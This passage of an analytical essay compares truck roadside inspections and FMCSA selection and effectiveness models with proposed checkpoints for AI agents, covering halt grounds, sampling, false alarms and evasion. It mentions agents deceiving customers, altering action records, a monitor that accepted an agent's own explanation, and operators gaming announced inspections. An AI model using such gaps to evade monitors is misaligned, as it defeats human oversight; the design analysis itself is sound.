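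The confusion over medical certificates suggests that checkpoints should also allow for outdated lists, which could cause them to halt agents with valid identifiers. A short grace period, or a second way to prove the operator's identity, would prevent these halts.

Running a revoked model version also counts as grounds for a halt, but with more reservations. A list can settle whether a version has been revoked, but a bank cannot normally tell which version an agent is running. It would need a statement from the company that serves the model, and there may be no such company if the operator runs an openly available model on its own hardware. The reason for the revocation matters too. A developer might withdraw one version because it leaks passwords and another because it costs too much to run, and only the first is a reason to halt agents immediately. CVSA's 2026 criteria include a chart of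 the seven types of federal out-of-service order. A list of revoked models could similarly state why each one is there and how soon agents have to stop using it.

Deception does not work as a general ground for a halt, although it can do serious damage before anyone reviews it. Suppose the shop's agent tells a customer that a bicycle will be ready on Friday when the workshop is full until Monday. A checkpoint that checks only the message cannot detect that it is false. With access to the workshop's calendar, it could catch the error, but it still might not be able to determine whether the agent misread the calendar or deliberately misled the customer. A narrower rule would work better, such as barring the agent from confirming a refund unless the payment record shows one.

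Tampering with records is another narrow ground that could cover some of the same harm. In 2026, CVSA added a criterion for tampering with a truck's electronic log that makes it impossible to tell what happened. The inspector doesn't have to reconstruct the driver's real hours before stopping the truck. A checkpoint could likewise halt an agent if someone had deleted or altered part of its action record, without first finding out what the record originally said. This would not catch a complete and convincing forgery. Overdrive reports that truck inspectors have had mixed success with the more sophisticated false logs.

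Discrimination usually becomes visible only across many decisions. An agent that screens applications to rent flats might accept 60 of 100 applicants from one ethnic group but 40 of 100 from another. The gap is a good reason to investigate, although differences in income might explain some of it, and checking a single refusal would not reveal it. Nobody could write a condition φ in Koch's form that separates a fair refusal from an unfair one before it happens. Koch would instead rely on system design, regular audits and human review of exceptions.

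If an audit found that the agent discriminated, the regulator could still order a halt, barring the operator from using any copy for screening until the operator had fixed the problem. The regulator would need to audit soon after the agent started work, because applicants who have lost out on a flat may not be able to get it later.

### Keeping the grounds up to date

A rule can meet all four of Koch's conditions and still prevent little harm, because meeting them doesn't show that the event it forbids is dangerous. A body that sets criteria for agents would have to check that separately. It could compare what halted agents had been about to do with what similar agents did where no such rule applied, and drop grounds that mostly caught harmless behaviour.

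It could also test a proposed ground for consistency by giving copies of the same recorded agent runs to several checkpoints and seeing how often they reached the same decision. CVSA learned from experience that inspectors disagreed about wheel hubs, but this test could reveal such disagreements about agents before a rule took effect.

CVSA's normal procedure takes about six months from proposal to enforcement, which is probably too slow for a newly discovered way to hijack agents. An emergency procedure would be faster, but the English criterion shows that it can let a political deadline override the usual vote. One compromise would let a small board add a ground immediately and have it expire after 90 days unless the full membership approves it.

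## Whether roadside halts reduce harm

The number of trucks that inspectors order off the road does not show how many crashes the orders prevent. FMCSA uses a model to estimate crashes prevented, and it estimates that inspections and traffic stops saved 472 lives in 2012. *Do Safety Inspections Improve Safety?* (Liang, 2023) compared trucks' crash records before and after inspections and found that crashes became more frequent. Both results have serious weaknesses, and neither shows what would happen if inspections stopped.

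### How FMCSA estimates the lives saved

FMCSA's Roadside Intervention Effectiveness Model covers ordinary violations as well as those that put a truck or driver out of service. Horton and Segev (2016), in *FMCSA Safety Program Effectiveness Measurement*, describe the steps:

1. Analysts sort violations into groups of related faults.
2. For each group, they estimate the chance that the fault contributes to a crash during one day's driving. They do this by comparing how often inspectors find it after crashes with how often they find it in other inspections.
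3. They multiply this chance by the number of days for which they assume a correction lowers the risk.
4. They reduce the result to allow for faults that carriers don't fix in time. Carriers fix an estimated 69.9% of maintenance faults by the deadline.
5. They multiply by the number of inspections that found such a fault that year, and add up all the groups.
6. They multiply the total by the average numbers of deaths and injuries per crash.

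Steps 2 to 5 amount to this formula:

crashes prevented = Σ (r × d × c × n)

Here r is the daily crash risk from a fault, d the number of days the correction lasts, c the share of faults that carriers correct and n the number of inspections that found the fault. Suppose, with invented figures for r and d, that a maintenance fault causes 2 crashes per 100,000 days of driving and a repair lasts 60 days. If 500,000 inspections find the fault, the model gives:

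0.00002 × 60 × 0.699 × 500,000 ≈ 419 crashes prevented

The actual estimates for fiscal year 2012 were:

| | Crashes prevented | Injuries prevented | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside inspections | 8,721 | 5,341 | 285 |
| Traffic stops with an inspection | 5,703 | 3,492 | 187 |
| Total | 14,424 | 8,833 | 472 |

For 2013, Horton and Segev (2017) put the totals at 13,919 crashes and 448 lives.

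### A benefit assumed in advance

The model assumes that inspections that correct violations reduce crashes. None of the four quantities in its formula can be negative, so the result can't be either. The calculation also leaves out the crashes that inspected trucks later had. If those trucks had crashed twice as often after inspection, the estimate would still have been thousands of crashes prevented.

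The risk figures are based on real crashes, but finding a fault more often after crashes does not show that fixing it would have prevented them. A carrier that neglects its lamps may also send out tired drivers, and fixing the lamps would not prevent crashes caused by fatigue.

Because the model counts violations, recording more of them can also raise its estimate of crashes prevented. Wisconsin and Nevada each carried out about 27,500 roadside inspections in 2012, yet Horton and Segev credit Wisconsin's with preventing 164 crashes and Nevada's with 48. Wisconsin's inspectors may have been better at finding dangerous trucks, or they may have written down more faults.

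The estimates are also sensitive to the assumptions. An earlier version of the model, published by FMCSA, estimated that roadside inspections prevented 12,667 crashes in 2003, compared with 7,176 in the later version. Because it lacked data, FMCSA relied partly on expert judgement for the earlier figures, and it described its values as "intentionally conservative". The earlier version also included an allowance for deterrence, so the two versions may not cover quite the same effects. A National Academies report nevertheless cited the higher figure to support its view that roadside enforcement appeared to have directly improved safety.

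FMCSA spokesman Duane DeBruyne defended the model to CCJ by saying that its numbers are estimates and that any model has to make assumptions. That is reasonable for a model that helps the agency compare years or states. But the model's results can't help settle the dispute over whether inspections work, because the model assumes that they do.

The American Trucking Associations also pointed out that the model's estimate of lives saved fell from 735 in 2002 to 472 in 2012 despite increased funding. Avery Vise, president of the compliance firm TransComply, argued that either some deaths were avoidable or the model was "incomplete at best", Heavy Duty Trucking reports. Vise also suggested to CCJ that carriers might have become safer, leaving fewer violations to find. If fear of inspection led carriers to keep every truck in perfect condition, the model would estimate that inspections saved no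 lives.

FMCSA has a stronger method for measuring the effects of investigating a whole company or sending it a warning letter. FMCSA (2015) compared crash rates before and after these interventions at 16,829 carriers in fiscal year 2009, with 440,383 other carriers as a comparison group. The interventions reduced crash rates by an estimated 34.5% at carriers with up to five vehicles, but had no measurable effect at the largest carriers. This method can show that a programme failed, but it could overstate a success because a carrier that attracts attention after an unusually bad year may improve anyway.

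Moses and Savage (1995), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of United States Motor Carrier Safety Programs*, also found better evidence for checking companies. They estimated that audits of carriers' safety practices had benefits worth more than four times their cost. The direct benefits of roadside inspections exceeded the costs by 26% under the most favourable assumptions, but might fall below them under moderate ones. Those inspections delayed about 370,000 trucks a year for up to three hours while somebody fixed a problem. Moses and Savage also had to assume how many crashes inspections could address and how long the benefit lasted, so their estimate for inspections has some of the same weakness as the FMCSA model.

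### Crash records before and after inspections

Liang, an economist at Peking University, used records of more than 23 million trucks that inspectors had checked between 1996 and 2018. Inspection and crash records both include the vehicle identification number, so Liang could follow the same truck through both. The main analysis covers weigh-station inspections and compares the two weeks before each one with the two weeks that start on the day of the inspection. Leaving out two terms for inspections outside those four weeks, the equation is:

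Crashᵢₜ = γ Postᵢₜ + uᵢ + ηₜ + εᵢₜ

Crashᵢₜ is the number of crashes truck i has on day t. Postᵢₜ is 0 before the inspection and 1 from that day on. uᵢ is the truck's usual crash rate, so the analysis compares each truck only with itself. ηₜ accounts for differences between years, months and days of the week, and εᵢₜ is the remaining random variation. The main estimate is γ, the change in crashes after an inspection.

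Liang found that γ was 2.84 extra crashes a day per 100,000 trucks. The average over the four weeks was 6.37, so the increase was:

2.84 / 6.37 = 44.6%

Crashes are rare, so this amounts to about one extra crash for every 2,500 trucks over two weeks. A separate monthly analysis found that the increase was largest in the first two months and disappeared after a year, with no later drop to make up for it. Over that year, each inspection led to an estimated 0.00103 extra crashes. Inspectors carry out about 1.75 million weigh-station inspections a year, which gives:

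0.00103 × 1,750,000 ≈ 1,803 extra crashes a year

Liang puts their cost at about $1.6 billion. The 0.00103 is only about 5% of the crashes these trucks would normally have in a year, so the 44.6% applies to a short period and is not a lasting change.

Liang's explanation is that drivers know they are unlikely to be inspected again soon. A truck that passes a thorough inspection can get a CVSA sticker that generally exempts it from another for three months, and inspectors also tend to pass over trucks they have checked recently. Drivers may then speed, work longer hours or skip their pre-trip checks. Crashes that involved only the truck, such as running off the road, rose by 74.9%, while crashes with other moving vehicles rose by 28.6%. Records of fatal crashes also show more speeding, drunk driving and poor maintenance after inspections.

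### How well the result holds up

Liang tested several other explanations:

- **Chance or a general trend.** Liang took 205,423 trucks and moved their inspections to random dates, 500 times over. These placebo inspections produced no increase on average, and the real increase was well outside their range. Crash rates were also flat in the two weeks before real inspections.
- **Weather and traffic.** Inspections took place on slightly drier days than usual, and allowing for traffic made almost no difference.
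- **Inspections caused by crashes.** Police may call an inspector to a crash, so Liang excluded trucks inspected within 18 hours after one.
- **A change of driver.** The increase was 44.5% at firms with one truck and one driver.
- **Hurrying to make up lost time.** Crashes rose by similar percentages after short and long inspections, and a delay of under an hour could hardly explain two weeks of extra crashes.

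These tests make a coincidence unlikely, but the federal records contain only trucks that inspectors have checked at some point, so Liang had no uninspected trucks for comparison. The main analysis also excludes trucks with out-of-service violations, about a fifth of the total. Including them gives a similar increase of 43.5%, but no version of the analysis isolates the effect of a halt itself. Liang expects that more dangerous trucks would stay on the road without inspections, and does not recommend ending them.

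Part of the increase may come from which trucks reach a weigh station. A truck that was wrecked last week is in a repair yard and can't be inspected today. Inspected trucks have therefore mostly avoided a serious crash in recent days, which makes the crash rate before inspection look too low but doesn't affect the rate afterwards.

Liang tried to address this by looking only at crashes without deaths or injuries, and still found a 45.6% increase. But the federal file includes such a crash only if a vehicle had to be towed, so many of these trucks would have been off the road too. The placebo test doesn't solve the problem either, because its random dates could fall on days when a truck was under repair.

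Two of Liang's other results would fit this explanation. Crashes involving only the truck, which are probably the most likely to wreck it, rose the most. Fatal crashes more than tripled, from an average of 15 in each two-day period to 52. The problem affects the monthly analysis less, because that analysis uses only trucks that inspectors saw again at least two years later. It still shows an increase, although a much smaller one over the whole year.

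The evidence about drivers' expectations is also weaker than it first appears. Liang reports that 1.3% of trucks had another inspection within a week, 8.9% within 13 weeks and 19.9% within a year. The average weekly chance of another inspection was therefore highest straight after an inspection, at 1.3% in the first week, about 0.6% over the next 12 weeks and about 0.3% for the rest of the year. Inspectors may stop some trucks far more often than others, which could produce this pattern even if each truck's own chance fell after an inspection, but the figures do not show such a fall.

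Drivers might instead relax because passing an inspection convinces them that the truck is safe. Liang could not separate the two explanations. But crashes rose by 42.6% after inspections that found nothing wrong and by 46.6% after those that found lesser violations. Drivers who had just learned of a fault had little reason to feel safer, which counts against reassurance as the main cause.

*Do Safety Inspections Improve Safety?* does not seem to have appeared in a journal. A conference version dates from 2020, and Peking University lists the study among Liang's working papers.

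### States with less predictable inspections

If drivers respond to the risk of another inspection, crashes should rise less in states where that risk is higher or harder to predict. Liang found this pattern in three comparisons. The increase was smaller where trucks were more likely to face another inspection within three months. It was also smaller where inspectors often stopped recently inspected trucks. The estimated increase was 25% where the average gap between inspections was under a month and 64% where it was over a year.

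The third comparison was between states with more and less predictable inspection schedules. One state might inspect 60 trucks every Monday and 10 every Sunday, while another varies its numbers from week to week. Liang estimated that crashes rose by 52% after inspections in the states with the most predictable schedules and fell by 6% in those with the least predictable.

The 6% fall is the study's only sign that inspections might reduce crashes, and it is fragile. Liang got it by extending a straight line to a level of unpredictability 5.5 standard deviations above the average. States that inspect more trucks also tend to have larger swings in their daily inspection numbers, and when Liang allowed for the number of inspections, the estimated effect of unpredictability fell by about half. With that lower estimate and an average number of inspections, crashes would rise by about 18% even at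 the least predictable extreme. Unpredictable schedules still look better than predictable ones, but states also differ in their roads and traffic, and no state changed its schedule as an experiment.

### Why the two estimates cannot be combined

Subtracting Liang's 1,803 extra crashes from the 8,721 that roadside inspections prevent in FMCSA's model does not give the net benefit. The FMCSA figure depends on the assumption that corrections work. Liang compares crashes after an inspection with the same trucks' earlier crash rate, when the inspection programme was already running. If the prospect of inspection makes all drivers more careful, the comparison misses that benefit because it is present both before and after an inspection.

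The two conflict over trucks with lesser violations. In FMCSA's model, each corrected violation lowers the risk of a crash for some time afterwards, but Liang found that these trucks crashed more often in the following two weeks. The model doesn't account for drivers who fix a lamp and then drive faster. Liang's result is better evidence about what happens after an inspection because it uses actual crashes, though the problem of wrecked trucks makes the size of the increase doubtful.

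### What this could mean for AI agents

Neither study involved AI, so applying their findings to agents is an inference. Unlike a driver, an agent may not relax after passing a check, but its operator could. Suppose an inspector tests the bicycle shop's purchasing agent for a day and passes it. The owner might then stop reading the payment log, or raise the agent's limit from €1,000 an order to €5,000. A mistake could cost more than before, even though the agent had not changed.

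The remedy depends on why the owner relaxed. If the owner knows the next inspection is a year away, unpredictable follow-up checks could help. If the owner believes a pass means the agent is safe, the inspector should state what the test did not cover. A bank that automatically checks every payment leaves no gap between inspections, but the owner might still rely on the bank too much.

Counting halts would not show whether a checkpoint for agents prevents harm. Suppose a payment checkpoint stops 10,000 payments in a year, and the body running it assumes that 5% of them would have sent an average of €2,000 to criminals. It could then report:

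10,000 × 0.05 × €2,000 = €1,000,000 saved

If only 100 of the payments were fraudulent, the checkpoint could have saved at most €200,000. It would have saved less if some of the agents then paid the same criminals by credit card. The number of halts could also rise because agents got worse or the rules got stricter, and it could fall because operators fixed their agents or avoided the checkpoint.

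Measuring the harm prevented would require several kinds of data:

- confirmed losses, such as stolen money or leaked files, reported by banks and victims and not only by the checkpoint;
- agent identifiers that link those losses to particular agents, including agents that nobody inspected;
- the number of payments or other actions each agent took, since a busy agent has more chances to do harm;
- what happened after each halt, including whether the operator fixed the fault or the agent reached the same goal another way;
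- changes in the operator's own supervision after a pass, such as higher spending limits or fewer human approvals.

The best comparison would be to inspect a randomly chosen group of operators first, have the rest wait several months, and count confirmed losses in both groups. The count should continue to include agents that inspectors halt and agents that shut down after causing serious harm, to avoid the gap in the truck data. The checkpoint could keep refusing plainly fraudulent payments in both groups, so the trial would measure only what inspections add.

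Such a trial would need many agents if serious harm is rare. Suppose one uninspected agent in 10,000 causes a serious loss during the trial, and inspection halves that risk. With 10,000 agents in each group, the expected losses are 1 without inspection and 0.5 with it, too few to show whether inspection helps. With 500,000 in each group, they are 50 and 25, a difference that chance would seldom produce. A smaller trial would have to measure something more common, such as payments that operators later reverse, but this may be a poor guide to the most serious harm.

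## How many agents to inspect, and which ones

Officers at weigh stations inspect only a few of the trucks that arrive, so they need a way to choose which ones. Inspectors of AI agents would face the same choice on a larger scale, because a busy checkpoint might handle a million actions a day, and only a tiny share of them might break a rule.

### How FMCSA ranks carriers

FMCSA's Inspection Selection System gives every registered carrier a score from 1 to 100, which inspectors can look up when one of its trucks arrives. A carrier under a carrier-wide out-of-service order always scores 100. Inspection is recommended at 75 or above and optional from 50 to 74, meaning inspectors should check these carriers' trucks if they have time. Below 50, the truck can pass. These bands are only guidelines, according to FMCSA's *Inspection Selection System (ISS) for Compliance Safety Accountability (CSA)*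 (2012).

For carriers with enough data, the score comes from two years of inspections and crashes. FMCSA ranks each carrier in seven areas against others with similar numbers of inspections. Carriers that do badly in several areas usually land in the top band. So do carriers whose only problem is breaking hours-of-service limits, because those violations correlate strongly with crashes. A carrier whose only problem is a bad crash record lands in the optional band. Inspectors had advised FMCSA that a roadside check is not the best way to address crash history or unsafe driving. The ranking therefore depends partly on what an inspector could fix on the spot, as well as on how dangerous the carrier looks.

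Carriers with too little data normally score between 50 and 74, so a carrier doesn't get a "pass" merely because it has never been inspected. A carrier with one truck and no inspections gets 63, and one with more than 1,000 trucks and no inspections gets 69. A carrier that needs one more inspection before FMCSA can rate it properly gets 70 to 74.

FMCSA also picks some of these little-known carriers at random each month and raises their score to 99. Accounts differ on how many. The 2012 document puts the share at 1%, or about 10,000 carriers. Overdrive's *Are small carriers singled out for inspection?* (2017) repeats a figure of 10%, which it attributes to Bill Quade, then an FMCSA official in charge of enforcement. The 1% is more credible, since it appears in both the description and the detailed calculations, along with a matching number of carriers. The 10% might come from a different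 line in those calculations, under which carriers that are one inspection short make up 10% of the random group. It could also be a rough yearly figure, because a carrier with a 1% chance each month has this chance of selection at least once in a year:

1 − 0.99¹² = 0.114, or 11.4%

Fleetworthy's vendor guide *Understanding Inspection Selection System* (2025) still describes the random selection but gives no percentage, so FMCSA may have changed the share since 2012.

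The random draw can annoy careful drivers. Zach Beadle, a Texas owner-operator with a clean record, learned from the bypass company PrePass that his score had jumped to 99, apparently because he had not had enough inspections. Bypass services use this score, and Overdrive reported in 2013 that carriers scoring below 90 could skip stations about 95% of the time with PrePass, while those at 99 were told to pull in much more often. Inspectors examined Beadle's truck and trailer the day before the new score took effect and passed both.

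Scores help inspectors find bad trucks. The Upper Great Plains Transportation Institute analysed 39,819 inspections from ten states in 1996, when the system was new. Inspectors put 33.7% of vehicles out of service where the system had recommended an inspection, and 20.0% where it had not. For drivers the gap was smaller, 13.5% against 9.9%. But an inspector who checked only the recommended vehicles would have missed the one in five others that had a fault serious enough to stop them.

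### What Roadcheck can and cannot measure

Roadcheck is a three-day period each year when inspectors across North America check trucks intensively. The table combines CVSA's 2025 results with figures from Heavy Duty Trucking's *CVSA Releases 2024 International Roadcheck Results* (2024) and FleetOwner's *CVSA releases 2026 Roadcheck results highlighting vehicle and driver violations* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
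|---|---|---|---|
| All inspections | 48,761 | 56,178 | 54,575 |
| Vehicles put out of service | 9,345 | 10,148 | 10,350 |
| As a share of all inspections | 19.2% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| As a share of vehicle inspections | 23.0% | 22.6% | about 23% |
| Drivers put out of service | 2,290 | 3,342 | 3,184 |
| As a share of all inspections | 4.7% | 5.9% | 5.8% |

The vehicle rate barely changed from 2024 to 2026, whether or not driver-only inspections are counted. The headline rates were 23% in 2024, 18.1% in 2025 and 19% in 2026, but the drop after 2024 reflects a change in method. The 2024 figure left out driver-only inspections, and the later figures included them.

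Like the yearly rates, these don't show what share of all trucks is unfit to drive. Very few ordinary inspections select trucks at random, according to the compliance company J. J. Keller. Roadcheck comes closer to a random sample. CVSA's Steve Keppler told Heavy Duty Trucking in the early 2000s that most inspectors take the next available vehicle when they finish the last one, and that some pick at random. But carriers know the dates, so the trucks on the road that week may not be typical. According to an analysis on FMCSA's website, it is "fundamentally unsound to generalize" from inspected vehicles to all carriers.

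Choosing trucks at random is the only direct way to get the overall rate. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), which oversaw truck safety before FMCSA existed, did this in summer 1996 for its *National Fleet Safety Survey 1996*. From more than 10,000 random Level I inspections, FHWA estimated that 29% of vehicles and 5% of drivers on the road would be put out of service. FMCSA ran random surveys of both trucks and buses in 2003.

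The 29% from the 1996 random survey is higher than the 22.6% from ordinary vehicle inspections in 2023, even though officers now pick many of those trucks because they look bad. Trucks may have improved since 1996, but the two figures are hard to compare. The survey used only the most thorough type of inspection, many of the 2023 inspections didn't include the underside of the truck, and the criteria have changed. A body that inspected AI agents would also have trouble comparing years unless it repeated the same random survey each time.

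### Announced and surprise campaigns

CVSA gives carriers plenty of notice of Roadcheck. In November 2026 it announced that the next one would run from 11 to 13 May 2027, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *CVSA Sets 2027 International Roadcheck Dates* (2026). Closer to the event, it normally names the violations that will get special attention. Giving this much notice seems an odd way to catch offenders. *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018), a study of restaurant and food-shop inspections in Los Angeles, describes the usual worry that firms will comply only when they expect an inspection.

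*How do trucking companies respond to announced versus unannounced safety crackdowns?* (Balthrop and Scott, 2023) covers nearly 10 million truck inspections from 2012 to 2016, a period with both kinds of campaign. Maintenance violations fell by 1.8% over the two months around each announced campaign on equipment, according to *Many Truckers Will Stay Home During This Week's Inspection Blitz* (Gordon, 2022). Announced campaigns on drivers' compliance cut driver violations by 1.2%, but only for two weeks. Surprise campaigns had no such effect.

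In FreightWaves' *The ‘ingenious strategy’ behind most truckers’ least favorite week of the year*, Balthrop explains that inspections are so rare that a driver can go years without one. An announced campaign raises the risk of inspection enough, for a few days, to make repairing the truck worthwhile. A surprise campaign ends before most carriers hear of it, so it gives them no reason to prepare.

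The drawback of announcing inspections is that some carriers stay away. Gordon estimates that 14 to 16% of single-truck carriers stay home. The 2021 working paper put the share at about 5%, according to *Announced truck inspection blitzes make lasting gains, researchers say*, and Balthrop gave FreightWaves a similar figure. The estimates may measure slightly different things. The average age of inspected trucks also drops during announced campaigns, which suggests that owners park the older ones. Freight prices also suggest that some trucks stay off the road. Transport Topics' *CVSA Roadcheck Blitz Checks for Secure Records and Cargo* (2026) reports that rates for refrigerated loads rose by a third in Roadcheck week, though a wider shortage of trucks had already pushed prices up.

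Balthrop and Scott still favour announcing most campaigns, because a carrier with thousands of trucks can't park them all and has to get them ready. The largest 1% of carriers drove 59% of truck miles in 2016. Drivers who stay home may still get their trucks serviced. Mike Crawford, a Missouri owner-operator, told Overdrive (2021) that he sits out Roadcheck every year and uses the time to have a mechanic go over his 1994 truck.

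A drop in violations during the event could mean only that bad trucks stayed parked. The improvement in the weeks before and after is better evidence of real repairs, but 1.8% is small, and it measures violations, not crashes. A rough comparison from 2026 shows little difference between what announced and surprise campaigns find. In an announced week in August, inspectors took 15.1% of 14,165 US vehicles off the road for brake problems, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Brake Problems Sideline 15% of Inspected Trucks* (2026). On the surprise day in April, the US rate was 13.9%, CDLLife reports.

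Announced campaigns would probably work less well for AI agents. To prepare for one, a large carrier has to repair its trucks, and the new brakes are still there the following month. A large retailer could give thousands of agents stricter instructions for three days and then restore the old ones, with little effort or expense. Inspectors might do better to announce the subject of a campaign but keep the date secret. If operators knew that inspectors would look for out-of-date permissions some time this year, they would have a reason to fix them and keep them current. Unpredictable timing would also fit Liang's finding that crashes rose less after inspections in states with less regular schedules.

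### How many random checks it takes

Suppose a share r of agents' actions break a rule, and an inspector checks n of them at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − r of finding nothing, so the chance of finding at least one violation is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

To be 95% sure of finding one, the inspector needs (1 − r)ⁿ to be no more than 0.05, which gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

If one action in a thousand is a violation, r is 0.001 and n is 2,995. When r is small, n is approximately 3/r.

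| Share of violations | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20%, roughly the rate in truck inspections | 14 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

An inspector needs about 3,000 random checks whether the agents take a million actions a day or a billion. An inspector who finds no violations in 2,995 random checks can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below 0.1%. That rules out a common problem, but at a rate just under 0.1%, a billion actions a day would still include nearly a million violations.

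The formula assumes that checks detect every violation present. If they detect only 90% of violations, r is effectively 0.0009 and the inspector needs 3,328 checks.

It also assumes that each check is independent, which may not be true when agents are copies of each other. Suppose 1,000 operators each run the same number of agents, each operator's agents are identical, and one operator's agents all have a fault. Inspectors who picked agents at random would need 2,995 checks to be 95% sure of reaching the faulty operator. If they checked one agent from each operator, they would be certain to find the fault within 1,000 checks, as long as it shows up every time. An agent identifier that names the operator makes this sampling possible.

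Repeated audits of one organisation follow a similar formula. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes a company with 20 controls on its use of data, such as limits on who may see it. An auditor examines 8 of the 20 each year and recognises a faulty one 80% of the time. The chance of catching a particular fault is then 0.8 × 8/20 = 0.32 in one audit, and over three years:

1 − (1 − 0.32)³ = 0.686

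The book-length argument there is for improving detection and targeting rather than adding auditors. But the three-year figure holds only if each audit has an independent chance of finding the fault. An auditor who examines the same 8 controls each year will never find a fault in the other 12.

### When operators respond to the inspection rate

The sampling formula treats the violation rate as fixed, but an operator may break more rules if inspections are rare. Economists study this as an inspection game. Suppose the bicycle shop's owner can save b by letting the agent skip a required approval. A check costs the inspector c and always catches and prevents the violation, so the shop saves nothing and pays a penalty F. An unchecked violation does harm h, which the inspector counts as a loss. The table lists the shop's result first and the inspector's second.

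| | Inspector checks | Inspector does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Shop complies | 0, −c | 0, 0 |
| Shop violates | −F, −c | b, −h |

If a check costs less than the harm from a violation, neither side can settle on one choice. An inspector who never checked would tempt the shop to violate, which would make checking worthwhile. Once the inspector always checked, the shop would comply and the checks would waste money. According to *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), games of this kind have only one equilibrium, in which both sides act partly at random, so some inspection and some violation always remain.

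To find the equilibrium, let q be the chance of a check. The shop is indifferent between complying and violating when its expected gain from violating is zero:

(1 − q)b − qF = 0, so q = b / (b + F)

Let p be the chance that the shop violates. The inspector is indifferent when the cost of a check equals the expected harm without one:

c = ph, so p = c / h

If a violation saves the shop €100 and the penalty is €900, the inspector checks 10% of the time (100/1,000). If a check costs €5 and an unchecked violation does €500 of harm, the shop violates 1% of the time.

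If the penalty rises to €4,900, the inspector cuts the inspection rate to 2%, but violations stay at 1% because p does not depend on F. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same "paradox of penalties" in a game between one AI system that solves problems and another that audits it. The paper also cites laboratory experiments with people in which higher penalties did lead to fewer inspections, but offenders responded to the penalties more strongly than the theory predicts.

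An inspector who can commit to a rate in advance does better. Suppose the law requires checks on 11% of these payments, whatever earlier checks have found. The shop's expected result from violating is now:

0.89 × €100 − 0.11 × €900 = −€10

A shop that cares only about money would always comply. The inspector would then find nothing month after month, and someone would propose cutting inspections to save money. A fixed minimum inspection rate protects against such cuts.

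If a check catches a violation only with probability d, the threshold inspection rate rises to b / (d(b + F)). At 50% detection the inspector has to check 20% of payments instead of 10%, and below 10% detection even checking every payment would not deter the shop. The game also assumes that the shop can't avoid the check. If it can, dodging an inspection would have to cost the shop at least as much as failing one.

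### Rare violations and false alarms

Sampling may still be useful when software can check every action, because most alarms can be false even if the software is accurate. Suppose a million agent actions pass through a checkpoint each day, 0.1% of them break a rule, and the software flags 95% of violations and 1% of harmless actions. It would raise 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones a day. These rates are invented, but the same calculation works for others.

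| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless actions | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags (8.7%) are correct. A checkpoint that halted an agent at every flag would stop more than ten harmless actions for each violation it caught. Having people review the flags at five minutes each would take about 912 hours a day, or 114 full-time reviewers.

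Truck inspectors seldom face this problem, because serious faults are so common among the trucks they check. If the same software, with the same error rates, checked 1,000 trucks of which 200 were unfit, it would flag 190 of the unfit trucks and 8 of the others, so 96% of its flags would be correct.

Catching more violations does little to raise the share of flags that are correct. With 99% detection, the million actions would produce 990 correct flags and still 9,990 false ones, so 9% would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would instead leave 950 correct flags and 999 false ones, so nearly half would be correct. A narrow rule with a definite answer, such as whether a payment has the required approval, should produce far fewer false alarms than a general search for suspicious behaviour.

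### Screening all agents and inspecting a few

A second, more careful check can narrow down which flagged agents to halt. Weigh stations already work roughly like this. An opinion column in Heavy Duty Trucking argues for adding a five-minute walk around each truck to decide which ones to inspect more closely.

For the million actions, the first check would be cheap and would cover everything. The second might examine the agent's whole path and ask the operator for missing records. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real violations that reach it and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless actions:

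950 × 0.90 = 855 violations

9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200 harmless actions

With the second check, 81% of the confirmed cases are real violations. Reviewing all 1,055 at five minutes each would take about 88 hours a day, which is work for 11 people instead of 114. But the checkpoint misses 145 violations a day instead of 50. It could hold the 10,940 flagged actions while the second check runs, and halt an agent only after confirmation. Holding works better for a payment, which can usually wait, than for an action whose delay would leave the agent's task half finished.

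The sum assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. If both accept the agent's own explanation, as Anthropic's monitor did in the malicious package case, the second check adds much less. The second check would be safer if it relied on something the agent did not write, such as the supplier's records or the approval itself.

To find a kind of violation that the first check never flags, the checkpoint would also have to send a random sample of unflagged actions to the deeper check. If a new kind of violation made up 0.1% of all actions, sampling about 3,330 actions a day would give a 95% chance of catching it on the first day. A kind one-tenth as common would take about ten days to catch with the same probability. The deeper check would then handle about 14,270 actions a day, including the flagged ones, or 1.4% of the total. The random sample would add about 67 false confirmations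 a day.

Random checks are a poor way to count how many known violations the first check misses. Only 50 of the 989,060 unflagged actions are violations, and the deeper check detects only 90% of violations, so inspectors would need about 66,000 deep checks for a 95% chance of finding even one. They could measure the first check's miss rate with less work by sending test violations through the checkpoint, such as payments to an account they control, and counting how many it flags.

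The remaining deep inspections could go to operators chosen by a score like FMCSA's. Confirmed violations by an operator's other agents would raise the score, and so would permission to move large sums. An operator with no record would start with a middle score, as a new carrier does, and inspectors could raise its priority until they knew more.

FMCSA's random draw would need to change for agents. It covers only carriers with little data, so it never selects a carrier with a long good record. That is tolerable for trucks because a fleet's condition usually declines gradually and ordinary inspections will catch some of the decline. But an operator can change the model behind thousands of agents overnight, and its good record then describes software it no longer runs. The random share for agents should therefore include the operators with the best records. A change of model or permissions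 should also count as a loss of data and move the operator back towards the middle of the scale.

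## Why operators evade checkpoints and what reduces it

Choosing the right trucks to inspect achieves little if they never reach an inspector. Carriers keep trucks away from weigh stations, falsify drivers' records and register under new names. Some are hiding a fault or an overweight load, while others only want to save a few minutes. A remedy that works on one group may fail on the other.

### Going round the scale

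In *The Avoidance of Weigh Stations in Virginia by Overweight Trucks*, Cottrell (1992) used sensors to weigh moving trucks on roads that drivers could take to bypass two stations on Interstate 81. On these roads, 11% of trucks were overweight near one station and 14% near the other. Cottrell assumed that all the overweight trucks were avoiding the station, because following each truck off the highway and back would have taken too much work. But on three other Virginia roads, away from weigh stations, 12 to 27% of trucks were overweight. The figures from the bypass roads may therefore reflect how common overloading was more than they reflect evasion.

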